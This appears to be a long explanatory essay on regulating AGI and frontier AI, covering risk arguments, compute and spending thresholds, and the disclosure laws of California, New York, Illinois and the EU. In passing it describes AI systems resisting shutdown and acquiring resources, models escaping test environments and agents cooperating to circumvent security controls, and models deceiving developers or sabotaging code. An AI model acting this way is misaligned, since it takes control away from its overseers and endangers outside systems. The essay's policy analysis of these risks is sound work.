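# Regulating AGI research through transparency, testing and incentives for safety

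## Where the idea of regulating AGI research came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks, including new ones. This definition follows *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), which contrasts AGI with "narrow" AI that reaches that level only in particular domains, such as chess or arithmetic. Regulating AGI research means using law or public money to change how people develop AGI. A handful of academics and futurists began to propose this in the 2000s, when few computer scientists saw AGI as a serious threat. Lawmakers took up the idea seriously in the 2020s, and proposals now range from a duty to publish a few facts to an outright ban.

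Lawmakers have mostly targeted frontier models rather than AGI, which is harder to identify. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" is a weaker term than "general intelligence" because a general-purpose model can attempt many kinds of task but need not match people at them. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, and each law sets its own test for which companies count.

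Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, and capability research aims to make them able to do more. One project can do both, which makes it hard for a government to encourage one without the other. Sotala and Yampolskiy took up a plan they called differential intellectual progress, under which safety work should outpace capability work so that people know how to build safe superhuman AI before they can build any other kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier put a similar idea more bluntly, as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones.

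### Why AGI might be dangerous, and why it might not

Sotala and Yampolskiy defined a catastrophic risk as one that might kill ten million people or more. They described a slow way and a fast way for AGI to become powerful enough to do that. In the slow one, companies hand work to machines because machines are cheaper, the machines make more and more of the decisions, and eventually nobody can easily replace them. In the fast one, AGI becomes powerful suddenly. If computing hardware is already plentiful when someone writes the first AGI program, the owner could run thousands or millions of copies at once, or the AGI might design faster hardware or better software for itself.

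Either route is possible without malice on the machine's part, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach once someone has switched the system off. An AGI with slightly wrong goals would therefore have reason to acquire resources and resist interference. Nobody knows how to write down the right goals. In one of the survey's examples, a machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted only what was easy to supply.

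Many people have rejected some step of this argument. Among the doubters Sotala and Yampolskiy collected, the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker thought AGI was a long way off, and others expected it to be no more dangerous than earlier technologies. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that there are no good examples of algorithms that anyone could keep improving indefinitely. The legal scholar John McGinnis thought the fear came from picturing machines as people. *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010) argued that evolution gave animals a drive to put themselves first, and that AI need not have any such history. McGinnis granted that an AGI might be indifferent to human welfare, but held that programmers could fix indifference much more easily than malevolence, by making the system weigh human values.

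That last claim is crucial, because an AGI without any malice is still dangerous if programmers cannot specify human values well enough, and most of the danger goes away if they can. The argument that AGI is too distant to worry about has weakened. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, recorded that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and systems have become considerably more capable since the report came out in February. They thought that progress up to 2030 could plausibly plateau, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically. They also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

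### The economic case for public action

The usual argument that companies building AGI would not take enough care by themselves, even granting that AGI is dangerous, rests on three premises.

1. A developer does not bear all the harm that its systems may cause.
2. Knowledge about safety benefits people who did not pay for it.
3. Competitors may cut safety to get ahead.

Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. A developer collects the revenue from a more capable model, but the losses from a catastrophe would fall on everyone, including people who never used the product. No company could compensate the victims of an event that killed ten million people, so even a developer that expects to be sued will consider only part of the damage. Its owners and staff would suffer too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but they would bear only a tiny share of the loss.

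The premise about knowledge concerns what economists call a public good. Sotala and Yampolskiy, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggested that research might show whole classes of AGI design to be fundamentally unsafe. Publishing such a finding would help every developer, including those that spent nothing on it. A company that sets its research budget by its own expected gain will therefore fund less of this work than everyone together would want. Keeping the finding secret would be worse, since rivals would go on building the dangerous design.

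In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, the lawyer Grant Wilson (2013) cited a warning from AI researchers about an arms race in which the developer most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. Wilson had countries in mind, but the reasoning also applies to companies. A developer that would prefer to be careful may still hurry if it expects a careless rival to finish first, and later authors modeled this race formally. One careful company does not solve the problem, either. Sotala and Yampolskiy stressed that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, must be safe or at least unable to do considerable harm.

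If the premises hold, companies left alone will probably spend too little on safety, but a given law might not improve matters. Officials may know less than the developers they supervise, and a badly written rule may slow careful companies while careless ones ignore it. Winter and Bullock, who favor public action, concede much of this in *Radical Optionality*. They expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate, even compared with earlier emerging technologies, where regulators have a mixed record. They also describe the opposing view, which they associate with the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, that government should enforce existing laws, help industry write voluntary standards, and otherwise let developers build without asking permission.

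The premises also point to different remedies. Making developers pay for the harm they cause addresses harm to outsiders, but it would not by itself get safety discoveries published. Public money can pay for those discoveries without changing the race. A rule can slow the race only if it binds a developer's competitors too, and much of the early debate was about whether any government could impose such a rule.

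### The first proposals

People have worried since at least the 1860s that machines could surpass their makers. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. Bill Joy, the chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, advanced the argument about policy in April 2000 when he called for "relinquishment" in *Wired* magazine. He argued that people should give up certain lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because the results would be too dangerous to control.

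Several writers then looked for less drastic options than giving up the technology. James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, argued in 2001 that governments should regulate AGI as they had earlier technologies, through state agencies and international cooperation. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner suggested a law under which a federal board would review dangerous research projects and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. McGinnis thought regulation futile and wanted the United States to fund research into "friendly" AI instead. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Yampolskiy and Fox called AGI research without careful safety design unethical and proposed review boards like those that vet medical experiments. Wilson proposed a treaty that would oblige states to act once a body of experts found reasonable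 grounds for concern about a technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy classified all of these proposals in their survey, separating proposals to regulate research from proposals to do nothing, to absorb AGI into existing institutions, to merge with machines or to give up AGI research altogether.

These authors were not all equally worried about AI. Wilson's treaty covered bioengineering and nanotechnology as well, and Wilson judged that only bioengineering posed an immediate global danger. Several advocates of regulation were also vague about what it would involve, according to *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short encyclopedia entry by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell on the community site LessWrong.

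McGinnis and Hughes disagreed most sharply over enforcement, and both used nuclear weapons as their example. McGinnis took Iran and North Korea as proof that international bodies cannot verify a ban even on nuclear bombs, which take large factories to build, whereas AI research "can be done in a garage." Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, observed that states had never been willing to abolish technologies with peaceful uses, but had made slight progress with agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian reactors and looks for hidden weapons programs. Hughes therefore rejected bans and called for international inspectors backed by real sanctions, but conceded that states had so far refused to create such powers.

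McGinnis's point that AI research can be done in a garage now looks like the weakest part of his case, at least for frontier models. By 2015 the legal scholar Matthew Scherer was arguing that governments could regulate AI because large corporations and public bodies were doing more and more of the work. Bengio and colleagues reported that developers had since announced data-center investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A regulator can find a company that spends on that scale. But it may not be able to reach one in another country, so McGinnis's objection still largely holds there.

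### Waiting for a Sputnik moment

In 2015 Sotala and Yampolskiy listed regulation among the more promising responses for the medium term, but they thought it unlikely to come soon because mainstream academic opinion did not take the threat seriously. An event that could change this has come to be called an "AGI Sputnik moment". Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who were then building an open-source AGI system called OpenCog, defined the term in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) as a technological achievement that makes it broadly evident to the public and policy makers that useful human-level AGI is possible in the short to medium term. The name refers to the Soviet satellite of 1957, which quickly convinced many Americans that they had a rival in space.

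As Kaj_Sotala and colleagues present the idea, governments might need such a moment before they regulate AGI research. Goertzel and Pitt were more pessimistic, arguing that governments were very unlikely to ban the research either before the moment or after it. Before it, they argued, AI is too useful, and too hard to divide into harmless and dangerous kinds, for any government to hold it back. Afterwards, its value would be so obvious that some countries would continue whatever the others did, and development would move faster than diplomacy. They allowed one exception, in which the technology stalls after the breakthrough and gives governments time to negotiate. They also thought a ban that some countries broke could be worse than none, since the work would move to states that cared less about ethics.

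In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading frontier developers in the United States, publicly warned that their own products posed existential risks. About a week later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described a burst of cooperation between Republicans and Democrats. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, citing swarms of rogue AI agents that had hacked into public websites. Other members were promoting a compulsory "kill switch" and a broader bill, the Frontier Act. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that China would not stand in AI's way. The Frontier Act had not become law by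 early December.

So alarm did move some members of Congress, which fits the looser version of the claim, though warnings and break-ins mattered more than any single technical feat. But not all regulation required alarm on that scale. Bengio and colleagues had already noted in February that a few jurisdictions were turning companies' voluntary safety practices into legal requirements. A defender of the claim could reply that the real Sputnik moment was the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a year before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. That may be right, but if the date can move that far, the claim is hard to test.

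Goertzel and Pitt's own prediction has been more accurate. None of the bills, as Solender described them, would ban AGI research, and their opponents cited innovation and China, much as Goertzel and Pitt had expected.

### Six kinds of measure

Legislators have many options short of a ban, and these are easy to confuse. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would help a novice make a biological weapon, and chose to release them with extra safeguards.

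A transparency duty requires the developer to tell the public or the government specified facts, such as what it found or what its safety framework is. A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Once the developer has disclosed these facts, it may release the model. A testing requirement applies earlier, because the developer might otherwise never look for dangers. It can require the developer to run an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, or to let outsiders audit its safety claims and practices. The developer may still release the model after a bad result unless the law attaches a consequence to that result.

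Under an approval regime, also called licensing, a developer may not train or release a model until an authority permits it. Pacing means managing when AI above a given capability level is developed, and it can delay even a developer whose own tests found no problems.

Under public funding, the government pays for safety research, such as work on safeguards that would keep a model from helping with weapons, and hopes that developers will adopt the results without being required to. Liability also leaves decisions about safety to the developer, but the developer has to pay if someone is hurt. Compulsory insurance, taxes and rewards change the price of unsafe work before anyone is harmed.

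## Deciding which research a rule covers

Each of these measures needs a criterion for deciding which projects it covers. Goertzel and Pitt argued that no clear line divides narrow AI from AGI, which would make "AGI research" a difficult criterion to apply. A team trying to improve translation software may find a method that an AGI would need. Developers could also describe their AGI research as translation work. Sotala and Yampolskiy drew a sharp distinction between narrow AI and AGI for simplicity, but warned that the real difference might be less clear.

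Regulators usually supervise a dangerous industry in advance by visiting its sites and inspecting its products. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) gives four reasons why this would be hard with AI. People can develop AI discreetly, with little equipment visible from outside. They may live in many countries. They may assemble a system from components, some of which other people wrote years earlier for other purposes. And an inspector who has the finished system may still be unable to find its dangerous features, because its workings are opaque.

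Scherer still thought regulation was possible, because governments have long supervised the kind of large organization that was taking over the work. That reason has become stronger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) counted only five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States. This concentration helps with secrecy and dispersal much more than with opacity, because officials who know which companies to inspect may still not understand what they find there.

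Lawmakers have therefore looked for facts that are easier to establish than whether a project is AGI research, such as how much computation went into a model, what it can do, how large its developer is, or what people use it for. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warned that a definition that is too broad would burden relatively harmless models. Several of the criteria in use do this and also leave out dangerous models because they are too narrow in other respects.

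### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can contest this and the European Commission can add models below this threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26.

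The attraction of this trigger is that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text that the developer has split into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. So:

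training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 500 billion parameters (5 × 10^11) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13) takes about 6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the European threshold and below California's.

Developers then usually train the model further, through fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. SB 53 adds the compute used for "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to that of the original training run. If the developer in the example spent another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model. A startup that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer,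 because the statute requires the developer itself to have used, or to intend to use, that much compute. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies another's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

Other questions about counting are harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether a developer should count the operations in a training run that failed and had to be restarted, or those used to generate artificial training data. They also asked what "training" would mean for a model that keeps learning after release. A company close to the threshold will prefer whichever answer keeps it below, and regulators may have to audit its training records to check its count.

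Even a perfect count would only be a proxy for danger. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, no published research shows that catastrophic risk begins at 10^26. Supporters of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, chose the number to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. OpenAI then released o1, which performed better by using more computation to answer each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

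The proxy also gets worse with time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the efficiency of AI training methods improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below even the European line after roughly fifteen months, and would take about 2.8 × 10^24 operations after two years. This calculation may overstate the fall, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrated this with invented numbers for a technique that gives a fourfold gain at 10^25 operations but only a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20. If the sixfold figure comes from models near the frontier, it may therefore not fully apply to smaller ones.

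*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, which puts them below California's threshold. Some of these models advanced the frontier. The total includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong. One reply to the post noted that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. If any of them did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California's law. But its models below the threshold would still not be frontier models, so duties that attach to each new frontier model would not apply to them.

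David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has the opposite complaint about a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic wrote. The bill would set the line at 10^25 FLOPs. Sacks predicted that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later argued that the cost would fall on smaller developers and give richer ones an edge, and put the leading models at about 10^27, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

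The figure of 10^27 is about right for the very largest models. Our World in Data, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top with about 9.4 × 10^26. But 10^27 is too high for most Claude models, including some at the frontier, so a line at 10^25 is not as far behind the leaders as Sacks suggested. Sacks's argument is stronger for the future. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that pace it grows a hundredfold in a little over three years. By then ordinary companies may be training models above 10^25, while the most efficient developers may get dangerous capabilities from less.

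Legislators can change the compute threshold, and SB 53 directs a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubted that this would be enough, since updating the threshold doesn't help if compute no longer tracks capability. Outsiders may also lack data on how much compute models used. Our World in Data found that about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

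### Measured capability

A law could instead apply to any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. This would directly target the abilities people fear, and it would cover even small, efficient models that have them.

Somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that this gives developers a reason not to test, because finding the danger brings them under the law. They also thought it too early to write some dangerous properties into a statute. Researchers disagree, for example, about how to measure a model's tendency to deceive its developers and what the existing experiments on deception show. If such properties appear, they will probably appear during training, when they are hardest to assess.

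The incentive to avoid testing seems fixable. A law can use compute or spending to decide which developers must run tests, then use the results to decide which of them have further obligations. Developers also routinely measure some things already, such as pretraining loss, which records how well a model predicts text before fine-tuning. OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed using it to pace development. But as Kaplan noted, pretraining loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds, and models learn much of their skill at science and coding through reinforcement learning.

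### The developer's size or spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted the law to apply to companies rather than models. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stressed that the amount was illustrative.

Their main argument for regulating companies rather than models is that many dangers do not come from any one model. A company might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even though none of them would reach a compute threshold. A law about models covers these cases only if somebody thought to add them, but a law about companies can require each company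 to manage its risks as a whole.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI companies to banks. American law regulates many financial firms as whole companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates drugs one at a time, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make that pill more dangerous. AI developers keep running and changing their systems after release, so the bank comparison seems better. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expected the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology, and thought legislators without technical training could follow the list more easily.

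This trigger still partly depends on a definition of AGI research. The sample text counts spending on work aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which is close to such a definition. The wording matters less here, since a company that spends several billion dollars a year on frontier models will be over the threshold on any sensible reading, but one that spends slightly more than $1 billion could argue for years about which of its spending counts.

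Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, the evasion would be obvious. Another objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far below the threshold. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, a developer could match today's best models in two years with about a thirty-sixth of the compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted that they had no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They maintained that the leading companies would still create new dangers that somebody needed to understand. That is a good reason to regulate those companies, but a spending trigger is better for discovering new dangers than for containing existing ones.

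In practice legislators combine triggers. SB 53 uses compute to identify frontier developers, then places heavier duties on those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is an odd choice, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would have the lighter duties. SB 27, a California bill of December 2026, would instead cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development over twelve months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations, according to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. This largely meets Sacks's objection, since a startup could pass 10^25 operations while spending far less than $1 billion. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues (2026),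 lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces as it puts SB 53 into effect.

### The argument for regulating uses and not research

Many people think all three of these triggers are aimed at the wrong thing. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI causes harm when somebody uses it for something.
2. The same model has good and bad uses, and nobody can list them all while researchers are still building it.
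3. Restricting research therefore gives up good uses along with bad ones, while restricting bad uses does not.

A use trigger applies to whoever uses AI for a specified purpose, such as deciding who gets a loan. Its supporters say that it leaves developers free to experiment and that existing law already covers many harmful uses. Identity fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the criminal uses AI. The argument is convincing for harms like unfair lending, because a bank can treat applicants unfairly with a very small model, and a rule about training compute would not protect them.

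Regulating uses is not clearly the lighter option. Ball and Ramakrishnan examined HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on people's access to jobs, insurance and other services. They argued that a firm might have needed an impact assessment just to post a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees it. A law about uses can burden nearly every company that has a computer, compared with perhaps ten companies for a law about frontier developers. However, this is an objection to broad drafting, which a legislature could avoid by listing fewer uses.

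The more important dispute is over premise 1. A model could cause harm before it has any users outside the company, for example if a thief copied it from the developer's servers or it broke out of a test. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A lawyer in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) said that hundreds of agents worked together to get around security controls and compromise outside infrastructure in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The governor's advisers recommended independent testing during training and development as well as deployment.

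These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they show that premise 1 is false if "use" means use by customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan added that flaws can enter a model during training and remain unnoticed. Customers can do little about a model's hidden tendency to deceive them, so it would be strange to make them legally responsible for it.

A defender of regulating uses could answer that running an experiment is also a use, and that the law should include it among the uses it regulates. That would work, but the position would lose most of its appeal, because developers would no longer be free to experiment as they liked.

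### Hard cases

The choice of trigger determines whether a rule covers a powerful model that a company uses only internally, a small model trained on the outputs of a large one, or a university laboratory.

| Trigger | Powerful model kept inside the company | Small model trained on a large one's outputs | University laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Covers it if duties begin before release | Usually does not cover it | Rarely covers it |
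| Measured capability | Covers it if someone must test it before release | Covers it if it is capable enough | Covers it if its model is capable enough |
| Developer's spending | Covers it | Covers it only if a large company made it | Almost never covers it |
| Use | Covers it only if the law lists AI research as a use | Covers the listed uses | Covers it only once someone applies the results |

Internal deployment usually means a developer's own use of a model, including for AI research, before or without public release. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) described how a model used this way could, if misaligned or compromised, insert weaknesses into code or corrupt its successors' training data. They thought the usual definition was too narrow because it covers only systems that nobody outside the company can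 use. They wanted to include publicly sold models that also have privileged access to the developer's training systems. If a law used the usual definition, a company could avoid its requirements by selling the model to a few customers.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and to send the state summaries, normally every quarter. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, although its preamble states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Enforcement depends heavily on what developers report, because outsiders cannot see inside AI laboratories, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. To close this gap, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed requiring developers to release a model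 publicly before using it for their own AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, sympathized but feared perverse incentives. One possible example is that a developer that wanted to use a risky model internally would first have to release it to the public.

Training a small model on a large one's outputs, called distillation, is a problem for any compute threshold. Suppose the small model has 10 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^23 operations. If the large model from the earlier example wrote a trillion of those tokens, generating them adds 10^24 operations, at about two per parameter for each token. The total is still far below both thresholds. A law could also count the 6 × 10^25 operations used to train the large model, which would put the small one over the European threshold. But a great deal of text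 on the internet now comes from AI, and a developer that trained on it would have to count compute from models it had never heard of. A capability trigger handles distillation much better, provided that someone is required to test small models.

A university laboratory will almost never reach 10^25 operations or spend $1 billion, and the EU AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Early proposals covered much more. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted review boards for AGI research in general, which would have included a professor with a new idea and a small computer. Most newer rules would not apply until someone spent heavily to build the professor's idea. This spares a lot of harmless science and is reasonable as long as dangerous systems need large budgets. If a small group found a way to build AGI cheaply, a law that relied on compute or spending would not apply to it.

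## Duties to disclose

Transparency duties differ in what the developer must disclose, to whom, and when. A company might have to publish its safety framework. It might have to send officials a confidential quarterly report, with details that would help thieves or rivals if they leaked. Or it might have to report an accident within three days. Whistleblower laws stop a company from punishing employees who disclose information, but don't require the company itself to disclose anything.

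California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers many of the same subjects. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

### Three state laws and a European code

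California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does then, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

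Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. For smaller developers, the report covers little more than the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Only large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. So a small company with a very dangerous model could satisfy the reporting rule without telling the public about the danger.

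New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature agreed to bring it close to California's law.

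*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, called the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is slightly more demanding than California's law. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York also forbids a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. This looks a little like licensing, though neither condition concerns the safety of the model.

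Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, closely follows both laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and adds compulsory outside audits. Its other reporting duties include regularly sending the state's emergency agency summaries of the risks from internal use, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

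The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares it with the American laws and with Chinese rules. Signing is voluntary, but a developer whose model poses systemic risk must comply with the AI Act whether or not it signs, and following the code is one way to show compliance. Signatories sort risks into tiers by measured capability. At least one tier must lie beyond what current models can do, and the company must estimate when its models will reach that tier, which gives officials time to prepare. Signatories send the full documents to the EU's AI Office, and the public usually gets a summary at most.

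| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Systemic risk, usually above 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
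| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and Attorney General | AI Office and national authorities |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for some employees | No section on them | Protection for employees | Signatories promise not to retaliate |

The penalties differ much more than the duties. California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each one after that. Neither act sets a fine for frontier developers below the revenue threshold, although they too must report incidents. In California, only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, but employees can sue over retaliation. New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier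 AI transparency and audit requirements* found no such right in the Illinois bill. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, equal to the maximum penalty for 1,500 violations in California.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

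SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York copied the list:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

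Most of this list applies only after somebody has been hurt. If a foreign government stole a frontier model and nobody was injured, the developer would apparently have nothing to report. The same may be true of many of the 2026 incidents in which models escaped from tests and attacked outside platforms, unless the model had also deceived its developer. Legislators chose this narrower scope when they amended the bill. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the changes, which included limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

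A narrow definition spares officials many trivial reports, but it also leaves out near misses. These are more common than disasters, and a regulator would learn a lot from them before anyone died. Singer and colleagues, who support SB 53, thought California still needed to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reached the government. The EU code does better here, because signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is hurt, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Under the code, a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

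The American deadlines differ in length and in when they begin. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by investigating slowly. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

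If a company doesn't report an incident, officials will probably hear of it from an employee or not at all. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies had financial incentives to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee used the letter to explain the purpose of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that year.

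Under SB 53, an employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent such reports. An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

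These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to find a problem in the training code might not qualify, although California's older law on reporting legal violations would still apply. Legislators also dropped contractors from the bill, which seems a mistake because a contractor who tests models may know as much as any employee.

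### How disclosure could make AI safer

A published document doesn't make a model safer by itself. Supporters expect disclosure to work roughly like this:

1. The facts that a developer discloses are true and relevant.
2. Someone who is able to act on them reads them.
3. That person acts.
4. The developer changes course.

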